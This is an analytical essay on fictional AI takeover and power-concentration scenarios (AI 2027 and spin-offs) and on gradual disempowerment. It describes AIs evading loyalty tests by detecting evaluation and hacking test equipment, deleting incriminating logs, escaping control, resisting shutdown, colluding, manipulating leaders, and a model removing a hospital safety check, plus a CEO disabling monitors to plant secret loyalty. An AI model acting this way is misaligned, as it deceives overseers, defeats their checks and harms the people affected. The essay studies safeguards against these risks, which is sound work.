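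In July 2027 OpenBrain's chief executive expects the government to start taking AI seriously soon, and fears it will nationalize his company or push him aside. He already uses Agent-3 as a sounding board for company policy. He also has a "helpful-only" version that never refuses a request, and nobody monitors it or logs his conversations with it. He asks whether it could make all of OpenBrain's AIs secretly loyal to him. It believes it could, with a team of copies, if someone disabled certain monitors, altered some logs and gave it access to certain databases and computers. The more he discusses the plan, the more convinced he becomes that it might work. He lacks the technical skill to do it himself and isn't comfortable asking his engineers, who might refuse or report him.

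In August the chief executive gives the order. OpenBrain has recently discovered Chinese spies, so he pretends to be running a confidential investigation into insider threats and asks a few submissive employees for the permissions he still needs. With the monitors off, the copies of Agent-3 retrain the company's AIs on doctored data. When Agent-4 comes into use, it seems to follow the Spec, but its real goal is to advance his interests.

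The government then sets up the Oversight Committee and takes away his special access, which he no longer needs. A few of the other members consider seizing more power. Agent-4, now superhumanly persuasive, talks them out of it by exaggerating the real risks of their plans. They have formal authority over Agent-4 and believe they made a prudent decision, but it is manipulating them on behalf of a fellow committee member.

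Agent-4 passes the loyalty on to Agent-5. In early 2028 Agent-5 and the committee persuade the government to merge the American AI projects, ostensibly to stay ahead of China. The heads of the rival companies distrust OpenBrain's chief executive and demand that their own AIs inspect Agent-5 for hidden loyalties, which the government allows. Agent-5 passes because it can tell when it is being tested, rearrange its internals to fool weaker AIs, and hack the testing equipment. The rivals still aren't convinced, but they are envious, and the government can see that they are.

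By late 2028, everyone with ambitions takes advice from Agent-5. It writes the chief executive's speeches, tells him what to post and advises him on his appearance. It helps other people in the same ways but less well, and it subtly sabotages his rivals at pivotal moments. It also tilts social media towards favourable stories about him. A politician with close ties to him wins the presidency and makes him a special advisor, and the chief executive gradually replaces the other presidential advisors with his own loyalists. The President stays in office but loses his power to this human advisor. In the end, Chinese diplomats settle everything with the chief executive before their leader meets the President for a handshake.

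The political half of this story is harder to believe than the technical half. Better speeches and a friendlier news feed might swing a close election, but it would take much more to bring someone to power who started with almost no chance. The plot requires either an AI that is extraordinarily good at politics or millions of copies of an excellent one, all making small adjustments at once.

### How likely is a human takeover?

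Members of the AI Futures Project put the chance that a chief executive uses AI to become dictator at between 2% and 20%, assuming AIs don't take over first. The overall chance is that estimate multiplied by the chance that AIs don't take over first. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that under current race conditions he thinks humans are more likely than not to lose control of AI. If the chance of avoiding that were 40%, for example, the overall range would be 0.8% to 8%. It would be higher if it included takeovers by small groups.

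Kastner's story for the AI Futures Project also assumes that developers can give an AI the goals they choose but can't reliably check which goals it has. He admits that these assumptions are in tension, since it is hard to see how a company could be sure it had given an AI the right goals without being able to check them. The chief executive in the story can't inspect Agent-5's goals either. If it were only using him and meant to turn on him later, everything until then would look basically the same from the outside. Kastner suggests that this might deter people from trying such a plan. But it would deter only those who doubted their AI, and the chief executive has spent a month discussing the plan with an assistant that never refuses him.

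nonplus (2026), in *Paths to extreme power concentration*, considers a wider range of culprits and estimates a 23% chance that a group of fewer than 25 will gain control of humanity's future. The estimate is conditional on superintelligence arriving this century and on AIs reliably doing what their controllers intend. Routes that involve only a company leader account for about 8%, largely because the company's own government would be able to notice its growing power and step in. Most of the risk involves a head of government, who might, for example, team up with a leading AI company. The numbers are largely gut estimates, as nonplus acknowledges, but the reasoning bears directly on Kastner's plot, in which the government fails to stop the company because it is taking the company's advice.

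### Withheld advice and poisoned advice

Kokotajlo and colleagues describe two ways someone who controlled a superhuman advisor could use it against political competitors. He could keep its advice from them, or let them have advice that the AI had secretly sabotaged for his benefit.

Suppose a governor and a senator are both running for president. If only the governor can consult the AI, the senator will probably lose, but she still makes her own decisions. If both consult it and it is secretly loyal to the governor, it might tell the senator to spend the last month of her campaign in a state she can't win. She would have done better without an advisor, yet she may be grateful for the advice. Either method can put the governor in office, but only the deliberately bad advice amounts to capture.

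Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), which Kastner draws on heavily, uses the term "exclusive access" for withheld advice. A few executives or officials could reserve the best AI for themselves, citing security or productivity. The AI might be perfectly honest with them. It could plan their political strategy, look for legal weaknesses in constitutional safeguards, and help a head of state work out which military AIs would support him in a coup. Exclusive access can also lead to secret loyalty, because someone with the best AI could use it to hide loyalties that nobody else's AI can detect. Kastner's story follows this order, starting with the chief executive's private access to an unmonitored model.

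AI advisors can be openly loyal to a leader. Forethought describes a popular president who insists that AIs throughout the government put his directives first, and who replaces officials with them despite protests and resignations. Open loyalty can also lead to secret loyalty. Kokotajlo and colleagues point out that if the Spec tells AIs to obey the chief executive, he could order them to make the next generation secretly obedient to him, and that this would probably be legal.

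A plotter could also be wrong about whether his AI is loyal. Forethought thinks people might stage a coup with a misaligned AI that was only pretending to be loyal, and might rule for a while before the AI removed them.

### What the proposed safeguards would catch

The safeguards in these works deal with different problems, and none of them covers all three columns below well.

| Safeguard | Advice reserved for one side | AI secretly loyal to one person | AI with aims of its own |
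|---|---|---|---|
| Advice logs open to the whole committee | Exposes private plotting | Little help once the loyalty exists | Little help |
| Equal access for both campaigns | Strong | None | None |
| Published principles for advice | Exposes open favouritism | Weak | Weak |
| Controls on company insiders | Some help | Strong | Weak |
| Several suppliers | Strong | Strong if they are about equally capable | Some help, unless the AIs collude |
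| *AI 2040*: open research, wide access | Strong | Fairly strong | Some help |

In the slowdown ending, the Oversight Committee's members, their staff and their AI assistants can all read the logs of every conversation with the AI, so no member can privately ask it for help against the others. Logs like these could have exposed Kastner's chief executive in July 2027, when he was still asking questions, if they had covered his unmonitored model. Once an AI is disloyal, the logs contain only its plausible answers, and the assistants that help people read them may be copies of the same AI. Open logs also wouldn't stop a committee whose members had agreed to keep power for themselves.

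Safer-3 could be the best campaign advisor in the world, but the logs now prevent any committee member from secretly using it that way in the 2028 election. The committee argues about who should have access. Some members think the sitting government should be able to ask which policies people want, and others reply that its opponents could say the same. The committee gives both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly because someone might otherwise go to the press. If the President can ask how to handle a crisis, his party's opponent can get the same advice and try to stop him taking the credit. This largely solves the problem of withheld advice, at least for the two big parties, but only if the AI serves both of them honestly. In Kastner's story, everyone can consult Agent-5, and this gives it the chance to sabotage them.

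Kokotajlo and colleagues also want developers to disclose the principles an AI uses to choose its advice. If the principles favoured the President, his opponents could see this and object. Kastner describes a way to evade this scrutiny, in which the internal Spec settles conflicts in the chief executive's favour but the public summary leaves this out. Even a complete and genuine Spec describes only how the developers wanted the AI to behave, which may differ from how it behaves after training.

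Controls on insiders apply before anyone has tampered with the AI. Kastner wants AI companies to monitor everyone who works there, using a system that not even the chief executive can switch off and that ideally no single person or AI fully understands. He would also require powerful AIs to follow the Spec inside the company, so that plotters have no helpful-only model to use. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* also recommends restricting access to such models. Forethought adds audits of the models, their training data and their training code. Kastner thinks a concerned government could prevent secret loyalties considerably more easily than misalignment. That seems right, because a human plotter has to ask for permissions and disable monitors, which somebody can notice, whereas the misaligned Agent-4 acquired its aims in ordinary training without anyone breaking a rule.

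Forethought recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent providers. A president with advisors from two rival companies could spot slanted advice by comparing their answers, and each company would have a reason to expose the other's tricks. This fails if one AI is far ahead of the rest, as when the rivals' AIs inspect Agent-5 and find nothing. It can also fail if the AIs make a deal with each other, as DeepCent-2 tries to do with Safer-4. Safer-4 reports the offer to the White House, but a disloyal AI would have kept quiet.

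A government worried about China also has a strong reason to give up this safeguard. In the slowdown ending, the President uses the Defense Production Act, a law that lets him direct private industry, to shut down the projects of the five companies trailing OpenBrain and transfer most of their computing power to OpenBrain. Its share of the world's AI computing power rises from 20% to 50%. The merger protects the American lead but leaves the President with a single AI advisor. Forethought advises governments not to centralize AI development unless doing so is necessary to reduce other risks.

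In *AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project recommends that companies make all AI research public and that governments allow dozens of companies around the world to catch up with the leaders. Otherwise, it argues, even if a company succeeded in aligning its AIs, a tiny group or one person would control the only superintelligences for some months. The AIs would present this group with options, some of which would amount to taking over the world.

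In Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who did some of the writing for *AI 2040*, explains that the plan would make advanced AI available to everyone in the world, up to a capability limit that America and China would raise together. Voters, politicians and the media would all use AI advisors and forecasting tools. Research would be open, but Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that customers' conversations would stay private. He compares the result to food with ingredient labels, where many similar products compete and buyers can see what is in them.

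In such a world, a leader could hardly reserve the best advice for himself, and a developer would struggle to build a secret loyalty into an AI whose training outsiders could examine. But because conversations would be private, nobody would see a politician asking for help with a plot, whereas the slowdown committee's rules would make the request visible. The plan relies instead on his opponents having equally good help. Misalignment is a harder problem for the plan, because companies that copy each other's published methods might also copy the same hidden flaw, and a second advisor would then be wrong in the same way as the first. To guard against this, the plan has AIs from different companies and countries monitor one another, and it keeps their abilities at about the level of the best humans until researchers have solved alignment. Kokotajlo sees roughly a 15% chance of total catastrophe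 even if governments carried out the plan.

Around 2040, when people are very certain that the AIs are aligned, the plan gives the AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons and leaves day-to-day policy to human governments. In Alexander's example, someone attempts a coup and tries to launch nuclear missiles, and the AI that controls them refuses. Kastner's chief executive would never face that refusal, because he gains power without a coup, through an election, an appointment and a great deal of advice. These all belong to the part of government that the plan leaves to humans.

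## How does a distrusted AI win over leaders who have been warned?

In *AI 2027*, the officials who take Agent-5's advice hear warnings about it only from critics whom most people no longer believe. In *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, the US government warns other countries about Agent-4 after testing it, judging it probably misaligned and publicly shutting it down. Agent-4 then writes to the leaders of several dozen countries, and more than a dozen governments start using it.

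Veld (2026) wrote the scenario with help from the AI Futures Project and made two main changes to *AI 2027*. OpenBrain has two American competitors, Elaris Labs and NeuroMorph, only a month behind it, and Agent-4 fights back when people try to shut it down. In smaller changes, alignment is slightly easier, the US government is somewhat more competent, and AIs rely more on persuasion and manipulation.

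### Two AIs test each other

In the scenario, Americans already have a reason to be wary of AI by the autumn of 2027. A NeuroMorph model updated the software that dispenses medication in a chain of hospitals and removed a rarely used safety check to make it run faster. The model knew there was a risk of overdoses but didn't tell the engineers, and four intensive-care patients died. These deaths make the public and the government more willing to act when the memo about Agent-4 leaks in October. One commenter on the AI Futures Project's website thought this was too hopeful and guessed that it would take about ten thousand deaths.

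After the leak, the President orders Agent-4 and Elara-3 to evaluate each other. Elara-3 is the main model of Elaris Labs, which has just absorbed NeuroMorph. It is aligned, but nobody can be sure of that, so Agent-4 tests it too. The Department of Energy sets up isolated copies of each AI and gives them the other's complete memory and logs. The copies spend a week running tests, some of which no human team could have designed without help. They search the memories for signs of plotting, set each other realistic tasks while watching for sabotage, and examine each other's internal activity for deception.

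Elara-3 grows confident that Agent-4 is working against its makers. But Agent-4 has already removed the most damning entries from its logs, and it keeps pointing to the moments when Elara-3 looked most suspicious. The scientists are left with two AIs that accuse each other, and they can't fully follow the reasoning of either. The White House concludes that Agent-4 is "more likely than not to be misaligned". According to the official report, more training probably wouldn't help, because a misaligned AI this capable could protect its goals from change. The President has Agent-4 shut down and lets Elara-3 keep running under strict controls.

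Veld thinks an aligned AI has an advantage in such a contest because false stories contain inconsistencies that the truth doesn't. In the scenario, that advantage is just enough to persuade Washington. A verdict of "more likely than not" is a good reason to stop using an AI if another is nearly as good, but it is also easy to doubt for anyone who wants to.

Chinese spies have stolen a copy of Agent-4, with secret help from Agent-4 itself, and DeepCent's researchers have to decide whether to keep using it. They ask DeepCent's own model, Deep-1, to help interpret the American results. Deep-1 is misaligned and has already made a pact with Agent-4, so it gently encourages their doubts. Most of the experts remain uncertain, but they lean towards thinking that Agent-4 is, if anything, more deeply aligned than Elara-3, and that the Americans condemned it for refusing to serve their ambitions. This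 explanation appeals to China's leaders, who already believed that the US wanted to dominate the world. DeepCent still freezes its copies of Agent-4, in case they sabotage the company. It can do without them because Deep-1 has learned so much from Agent-4 that it is now nearly as capable. DeepCent renames the improved model Deep-2.

### What Agent-4 offers

Agent-4 gets copies of itself out of US and Chinese control, and from early November any government with enough computing power can run it. It expects a better reception from other governments because only the US and China have a comparable AI. The others would give up much more by refusing Agent-4.

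Agent-4 begins its message by saying that the Americans shut it down because it wouldn't be a tool of American dominance, and that its values extend to all people and all nations. It then admits that leaders are right not to trust it completely. This admission does Agent-4 very little harm, since the leaders have all seen the published version of the American report, and it makes the rest of the message sound candid.

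Agent-4 then argues that the leaders should trust the United States even less than they trust Agent-4. It says that Washington wants other countries to become permanent clients or cease to exist, and will have the superintelligence to bring this about within a year. A leader who believes everything in the American report has to conclude that Agent-4 is probably unsafe, but she can still decide to use it if she thinks American supremacy is more dangerous.

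Part of this is true. In the scenario, the US has far more computing power for training AI than the rest of the world combined, and it is trying to build superintelligence. The prediction about dominance is also partly right. In the decades after the crisis, Elara-3 serves American goals, authoritarian governments fall, and the remaining countries join a world government led by the United States.

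Agent-4 also promises its hosts military and technological parity, but only "for the time being". This is meant to make them strong enough to get the US to halt its AI programme before they fall behind again. Agent-4 offers help with problems at home too.

The promise most likely to reassure a cautious leader is that she can see everything Agent-4 does and switch it off if it stops acting in the national interest. The American tests show that being able to see what it does is little protection. The Department of Energy had Agent-4's memory and logs, and a rival AI, Elara-3, to read them, but still got an ambiguous answer. A government without an AI like Elara-3 would understand very little of the activity it saw.

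The off switch works, at least at first. If Agent-4 only processes tax returns, a finance minister can turn it off on Monday and have clerks doing the work again by the end of the week. But the same message tells her that countries without Agent-4 will quickly fall behind those that have it. Her switch doesn't affect the copies in neighboring countries, so each month she has more to lose by using it. She also has to notice that something is wrong, and Agent-4 will be one of her main sources of information about that.

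Finally, Agent-4 mentions to leaders who might be tempted that its abilities are useful for personal and political gain. A president who accepts its help for that purpose has a reason to hide his dealings with it from his officials, who might otherwise have caught a problem.

An honest AI that the Americans had wrongly condemned could have sent much the same message, but it might have asked for a neutral panel to test it first. Agent-4's message instead includes instructions for installing it.

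### Why more than a dozen governments accept

The US responds within weeks with threats and a rival offer. Any government that hosts Agent-4 will face trade restrictions and lose its diplomats in Washington. Governments that stay away from it can share 15% of America's AI computing power and use the strongest version of Elara-3. In return they must let American auditors inspect their large data centres for traces of Agent-4, and the US will open its own data centres to foreign inspectors. The closest allies, including Britain, Japan, Germany and France, also get votes on some of the Oversight Committee's most important decisions.

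All the closest allies and a number of other countries accept the American offer of Elara-3. More than a dozen refuse, among them Russia, Iran, Brazil, India and Pakistan. They can have reason to refuse without believing Agent-4's account of itself. Elara-3 would run on American machines, and the offer doesn't guarantee access to later models, so a country that built its government around Elara-3 would depend on Washington's goodwill. Agent-4 runs on a country's own computers, where no foreign government can withdraw it. The countries that host Agent-4 start it on low-stakes tasks, which looks like a prudent way to get some of the benefit while they find out whether the Americans were right.

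Polling gives this part of the plot some support. Pew Research Center's *How People Around the World View AI* (2025) covered 25 countries, and in the median country 37% of adults trusted the US to regulate AI effectively while 48% did not. For China, the figures were 27% and 60%. But the pattern only loosely matches the scenario's two camps. At least six in ten Indians trusted the US on this, yet India hosts Agent-4 in the scenario. People in most of the European countries surveyed distrusted the US on AI regulation, but Germany and France sign up almost at once. Pew also surveyed the public rather than ministers, who have to consider treaties and trade, and it didn't ask anyone to choose between Washington and an AI that Washington had condemned.

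Once inside these governments, Agent-4 makes itself more necessary by helping hackers, terrorists and organized criminals. If anyone traces a crime to it, it says that somebody tricked it into ignoring its safeguards. Meanwhile, crime drops sharply in countries whose governments have few qualms about using Agent-4 for law enforcement and cyberdefence.

The trick is hard to detect because the drop in crime is real. A justice minister who wanted to know whether Agent-4 deserved the credit would see an improvement if she compared this month with last month. If she compared her country with a neighbour that refused Agent-4, the neighbour would look worse, because Agent-4 helps the criminals there but not the police. To uncover the trick, she would have to look back to the period before Agent-4 spread and ask why crime rose in so many countries at once.

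Agent-4 and Deep-2 also stoke international tension, using tens of thousands of fake accounts to spread hostility to the US. Agent-4 helps some of its hosts launch cyberattacks on American AI projects and recover when the US retaliates. As war starts to look likely, many governments put Agent-4 in charge of aiming their drones and cruise missiles, and it hacks into the military software of those that don't.

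This all happens between early November and early December. Kokotajlo's complaint that the upheavals come a bit too fast seems especially fair here. A defence ministry that was trying out an AI on minor tasks would have to let it aim missiles a few weeks later, despite knowing that the government of the AI's makers had shut it down. Fear might make some ministries do that, but it is harder to believe that many would do it at once.

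### Elara-3 persuades the White House

On 4 December, Iranian drones attack an Elaris data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Iran calls the attack a defensive measure to slow American AI, and Russia and China warn that further progress could justify a nuclear response. The attack itself is plausible. In March 2026, Iranian drones or missiles hit two Amazon data centres in the Emirates and one in Bahrain, disrupting banking and payments (Kahn, *Iran's attacks on Amazon data centers in UAE, Bahrain*, 2026).

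American leaders have just regained their lead in the race and are inclined to ignore the threats. Elara-3 changes their minds by telling them that ignoring such threats might normally be rational, but that Agent-4 and Deep-2 are behind many of these and don't fear retaliation the way human leaders do. The US destroys much of Iran's drone infrastructure but goes no further.

Agent-4 and Deep-2 had put their chance of taking over at only about 10%, and most of that depended on humans fighting each other. When the Americans don't escalate, the two AIs contact Elara-3 directly, with no human monitoring. They threaten a war they would probably lose and offer a settlement. Deep-2 would get half the resources of space, Agent-4 would get a quarter, and Elara-3 would manage the last quarter for the US and its allies. The rest follows the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. Consensus-1 would enforce both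 this bargain and a public treaty. Only Elara-3, the aligned AI, tells its government about the bargain. The White House decides it has no better option.

Like Safer-3, Elara-3 hasn't captured the leaders it advises, but they aren't in a strong position to disagree with it. They learn about the threat from one AI's account of its conversation with two others, and by then the terms have already been proposed. Elara-3 is also risk-averse and has accepted a smaller share than its side's strength would justify. A bolder negotiator might have got more or started a war, and the White House has no independent way to tell which.

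Readers also questioned the deal in comments to the AI Futures Project. One asked how Agent-4 and Deep-2 could prove that they had the weapons they claimed while keeping those weapons secret, and why other countries would sign a treaty in which the US gave up its lead for no obvious reason. Another thought the scenario overestimated how willing governments would be to hand over their negotiating power. In his commentary, Veld partly explains why the countries would sign. He says the leaders think the treaty is narrower than it is, such AIs can easily trick them, and most of their other options involve war. He also considers it plausible that the deal would collapse into a world war, and says he chose the version in which it holds largely because it was easier to model.

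### Deceiving governments without advising them

In Clymer's *How AI Takeover Might Happen in 2 years* (2025), an AI called U3 acts more directly. Some people at the company that built it worry about its alignment, but their colleagues ignore them because of competition with other companies and countries. U3 secretly gains control of the company's systems, then uses fabricated intelligence to start a war between major powers. *What if Agent-4 breaks out*, which compares several stories about escaped AIs, identifies the powers as the US and China and notes that the war stops short of the nuclear exchange U3 had hoped for. U3 then spreads engineered diseases and eventually confines the few survivors.

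U3 can deceive leaders with fabricated intelligence even if nobody appoints it as an advisor or likes it. Suppose a president sees intercepted messages that appear to show an attack is coming, consults his own generals, and orders a strike first to protect his country. His decision would be reasonable if the messages were genuine. A warning about U3 wouldn't help him unless he knew that the messages came from it, whereas the leaders who hear from Agent-4 at least know who is writing to them.

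A RAND exercise suggests that deception about the source of an attack could do a lot of damage. *Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four sessions in which participants played senior American officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. The players wanted incompatible responses depending on whether they blamed China, terrorists, a rogue AI or someone else. An AI that could plant convincing evidence about the culprit could therefore influence the response without recommending anything. But the players recognized the problem, and many made fast, reliable attribution a priority. Real officials might also wait for better evidence before going to war.

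### How exposed is a government that has been warned?

Both stories depend on governments fearing each other. In Clymer's, two powers are suspicious enough to go to war over false evidence. In Veld's, a larger group of countries fears American dominance more than it fears an AI whose loyalty is in doubt. Agent-4 can worsen the fear of American dominance but didn't create it.

The *Rogue Replication Timeline*, another spin-off from *AI 2027*, makes nearly the opposite assumption. Weaker AIs have been spreading out of control since mid-2026, causing so much trouble that governments everywhere want to cooperate. When Agent-4 breaks out in October 2027, the US and China respond by building an aligned superintelligence together. Much of the difference seems to come from experience. Every country in that timeline has suffered from rogue AIs, while most foreign leaders in Veld's scenario know of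 the danger mainly from a redacted American report. It is also harder to unite against an AI that offers help than one that makes threats. In one of the stories that *What if Agent-4 breaks out* summarizes, an escaped AI attacks infrastructure and then calls the US president with a list of demands, and the government sets up a defence programme within about a week.

Even in Veld's telling, most governments with a good alternative turn Agent-4 down. The US shuts it off, China freezes it, and America's closest allies choose Elara-3. The countries that accept it had an alternative too, but it came with foreign inspectors, and Washington could later take it away. Better terms might have won some of them over. The US could have shown them the full report or let their own scientists repeat the tests. It could even have let them run a version of Elara-3 on their own computers, though that would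 have given its rivals a very powerful AI.

A government that refuses Agent-4's advice still has to keep Agent-4 out of its weapons systems, which depends more on computer security than on judgement. It also has to judge correctly whether it can trust the AI it chooses instead. China's leaders heed the warning about Agent-4 but keep taking advice from Deep-2, which is working with Agent-4.

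## Can leaders lose control when no AI is plotting?

In *AI 2027* and its sequels, Agent-4, Agent-5 and Kastner's chief executive want the power that leaders lose. In gradual disempowerment, which Jan Kulveit and five co-authors first described in January 2025, leaders can lose power even if nobody wants to take it and each AI does more or less what its operators ask. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, presented the argument again at a leading machine-learning conference that July.

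### The argument in six claims

80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment*, which Cody Fenwick wrote in 2025, divides the argument into six claims:

1. Large systems such as economies and governments serve human interests fairly well. They also produce wars and pollution, but over time people have become richer and lived longer.
2. Several things keep these systems in line. People vote, people choose what to buy, and the systems can't run without human work and thought.
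3. A system that relies less on people and more on AI will serve people less well.
4. AI may win key jobs partly because it pursues its instructions more ruthlessly than a person would, and this could pull the system further from what people want.
5. Trouble in one system can spread to others. Rich companies, for example, have often influenced governments.
6. People could therefore lose power gradually, perhaps permanently, and in the extreme case die out.

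The third claim is hard to test because no country has stopped needing its people. The nearest cases are countries that rely on oil revenue. Their rulers need little tax from citizens, and many allow them little say in government. Norway is an exception, but it was a stable democracy before it found oil. If AI has a similar effect, whether citizens keep their say may depend largely on how good a country's institutions are when AI arrives.

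### Votes, purchases and being needed

Votes and purchases are explicit controls, which people use to get what they want from a government or a company. Kulveit and colleagues argue that people also have implicit control, which comes from being needed. An institution that depends on human work has to keep its workers reasonably healthy, skilled and willing, whether or not anyone in charge cares about them.

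Suppose a government gets most of its money by taxing wages. If it neglects the schools, wages eventually fall, and so does its income, so even a selfish government has a reason to pay teachers. Now suppose AI replaces most workers and the companies that run the AI pay nearly all the tax. Parents can still vote for better schools, but the government no longer loses money when the schools are bad.

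David Duvenaud, a co-author of the paper and a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, discussed this with Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours in August 2025. He thinks Western states have treated people well for the last two or three centuries because educated, free citizens made them richer and better at war. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he said. Once people have no work, their main way of getting a larger share is to demand it. A state can tolerate some civil disobedience when most people have jobs to go to, but Duvenaud doubts that it could if 30 or 40% of the population were free all week to block roads. He therefore expects governments to take away the freedoms that make protest effective.

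He also expects voters to lose much of their influence. Politicians will promise to protect jobs and keep humans in charge, but whoever wins will find that the country can't risk falling behind its competitors. Voters will get angry and elect somebody else, who will have the same problem.

Being needed may protect people less than Duvenaud suggests. The Soviet Union educated its citizens and relied on them in its factories and armies, but it held no contested national elections until 1989. Still, people who no longer matter economically will find it harder to win back any rights they lose.

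### What a government would stop needing

Governments would adopt AI for ordinary reasons. It could handle claims faster and draft laws more carefully than officials, at lower cost, and a government that held back might fall behind rival states. Duvenaud thinks politicians who used AI would become more effective, and that voters would at first feel better represented.

Such a government would no longer need to tax its citizens' wages, or to recruit them as soldiers once machines could fight. It would also depend less on its officials' work and consent. Suppose a president wants to stop benefit payments to a region that voted against him. Today he needs clerks to stop the payments and police to deal with the protests, and some of them will refuse, stall or call a journalist, which an obedient AI might not do.

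The president gains power at first as the clerks and police officers who could refuse his orders leave. But they could also tell him what those orders were doing. Without them, he increasingly learns about his own government from the AI system that runs it.

Disempowerment can be relative or absolute. It is relative when people lose their share of influence but still live well, perhaps better than before. In a state like that, benefits arrive on time and courts decide cases in a day. Elections still change who signs the laws, but AI writes, interprets and applies them, and a new government can't do much about that.

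In absolute disempowerment, people can no longer protect even their basic interests. Kulveit and colleagues suggest that a state might come to treat human decision-making as an inefficiency or a security risk. Duvenaud imagines a family living in great comfort on an acre of land, long after people have left the economy to machines. As the machine economy grows, land and energy become scarce, and the government comes to see the family's acre as a criminal waste. He calls this one of the fuzzier parts of the story and admits that people might keep collecting a small income forever.

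The paper says very little about individual leaders and their advisors. Its most direct passage says that politicians "might ostensibly make the decisions" while asking AI which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the law already is. It doesn't follow any president or minister through this process, though other writers have.

### Leaders who do well by taking advice

In 80,000 Hours' version, politicians start using AI advisors to win elections and keep voters happy. It works, so their opponents get AI advisors too. None of them feels a loss of power at this stage, because they are winning more often or governing better.

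In a scenario described by 80,000 Hours, leaders run into trouble when they try to change course. A company board overrules its AI and the share price collapses, because the AI's strategy was much better. Government officials find that they don't understand the systems running key services well enough to change them. People notice only later that the systems are drifting away from human interests, pursuing measures of success, such as sales or approval ratings, that don't quite match what is good for people. 80,000 Hours is very uncertain about how likely any of this is.

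Duvenaud expects politicians to become "passthroughs" for systems like ChatGPT. He doesn't think this is necessarily bad in the short run, since good politicians already rely heavily on human advisors.

Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, has described the same thing happening to a president. Asked what keeps him up at night, he gave three worries, according to the Federal Reserve's *Transcript of Integrated Review of the Capital Framework for Large Banks Conference* (2025). The first two were that an enemy would misuse superintelligence and that an AI would refuse to let people turn it off. The third was that AI would take over by accident, "without a drop of malevolence from anyone". He asked what would happen if the President "cannot do better than following ChatGPT-7's recommendation" and can't really understand it. He also imagined handing OpenAI over to the same system. That might be right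 in any individual case, he said, but society would have moved much of its decision-making to something it doesn't fully understand.

Altman compared this to chess. After IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov, a human working with a computer could still beat a computer alone, for example by choosing the best of ten moves it suggested. Later, computers became so good that the human only made the team worse. Altman said this took two or three months, but teams of humans and computers were still winning tournaments in 2005, eight years after Kasparov's defeat. A leader might also spend some years usefully choosing from an AI's list, as the President does with Safer-3 in the slowdown ending of *AI 2027*. It would be harder for a president to tell when that period had ended than for a chess player, who finds out by losing games, because a president can't replay a year in office to see whether his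 own choice would have turned out better.

In a later conversation, transcribed in Rev's *Altman speaks at BlackRock's US Infrastructure Summit*, Altman was more cheerful about the same trend. He said the head of a large organization would probably soon be unable to do the job without relying heavily on AI. He already asks OpenAI's tools about his ideas for changing strategy before he mentions them to a colleague. He thinks a person will still have to take responsibility for the decisions, supervise the AIs and decide how far to trust their output. But the president in his earlier example can't judge how far to trust the AI's recommendation, because he doesn't understand it. Altman also sells AI, so his forecast that leaders will soon need it deserves some caution.

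*When Autonomy Breaks* (Krook, 2025) argues that deciding for oneself will eventually seem irrational. Krook assumes an AI that acts in people's best interests and is much cleverer than they are. A person can follow its advice and do well, or insist on choosing freely and do worse. He compares this to a conservatorship, in which a court decides that someone can't manage their own affairs and gives a guardian control of them. The singer Britney Spears spent 13 years in one, and continued to perform around the world while her father controlled her money and schedule. The analogy is imperfect because a court can end a conservatorship, but nobody would have that power over an AI that everyone relied on.

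Krook writes mostly about private life, but his argument applies more strongly to leaders. A woman who ignores good career advice mostly harms herself, but if a health minister overrules a better advisor, patients may die, and her opponents will say so in parliament. She therefore has both moral and career reasons to agree with the AI. Krook also claims that no reward can make up for lost autonomy. This is even harder to accept in government than in private life, because many voters would gladly give up some of a minister's autonomy for shorter hospital queues.

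Krook adds that people lose skills they no longer use, so a leader who later changed her mind might be unable to take back control. His evidence for this is fairly weak. He cites Microsoft researchers' survey of 319 people who use AI at work, in which those with more confidence in AI reported less critical thinking. But people may put less thought into a task without losing the ability to do it, and the survey relied on participants' own accounts.

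### A finance minister replaces her staff

Organizations can lose skills even if individuals keep theirs. Suppose a finance minister's economists forecast next year's tax revenue, and their forecasts are usually off by about 4%. When a forecast is too high, she has to cut spending in a hurry. An AI's forecasts are off by only 2%, so she adopts them and gives the forecasting team other work. She makes fewer emergency cuts, and nobody misses the economists' forecasts.

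Next she replaces her officials' briefings with the AI's. The officials' papers were long and often late, and the budget office regularly contradicted the tax office. The AI writes two clear pages overnight and answers her questions at once. She is now better informed than any of her predecessors. But she no longer hears the two offices disagree, and that was how she knew which figures to doubt.

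The ministry loses its staff last. The AI now does the routine work that junior officials used to learn from, so when senior officials retire, nobody is ready to succeed them. The minister leaves the posts empty and spends the money on nurses. This is popular, and the ministry's work gets no worse.

In the fifth year, the AI recommends ending the subsidy for rural buses and spending the money on power lines for data centres. The minister grew up in a village and dislikes the idea. She asks for the reasons and gets a good explanation, but it relies on a growth forecast that only the AI can produce and on thousands of documents that only the AI has read. She can follow every sentence but can't tell whether the explanation is right. The AI estimates that keeping the buses would cost the country two billion euros, and she has no other estimate, so she signs.

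The AI hasn't lied to the minister. Years ago, her ministry told it to aim for growth and low borrowing costs because both are easy to measure, and it is very good at achieving them. Old people who can no longer get to a clinic hardly affect either number. An official with thirty years' experience of regional budgets might have pointed this out, but the last one retired in the fourth year. Whether the AI has captured her is debatable, since its targets determine her decision but her own ministry chose them. Either way, she has lost control, because she can't tell when the targets no longer match what she wants.

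After the first change, she could have brought her forecasters back within a week. By the fifth year, training new ones would take several years, and their forecasts would still be worse than the AI's. Voters could remove her, but her successor would inherit the same AI and have no human forecasters either.

*Policy myopia as a mechanism of gradual disempowerment in Post-AGI governance* (2026) describes a similar cycle. Each time a government bypasses people, it loses some of its capacity for judgement, which makes bypassing them again more reasonable. In the end, people keep their votes and formal authority but can no longer contest the AI's decisions.

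The cycle isn't inevitable. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that people routinely delegate decisions while keeping ways to change the goals and the rules. It defines people as permanently disempowered only if they have lost their influence and have no realistic way to regain it. The finance minister could have kept ten economists to make their own forecasts, and asked people from the regions to review the AI's targets every year. But she would have had to defend the expense of the economists in every budget, even though their forecasts were usually worse than the ones she already had.

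### Would the people at the top see it coming?

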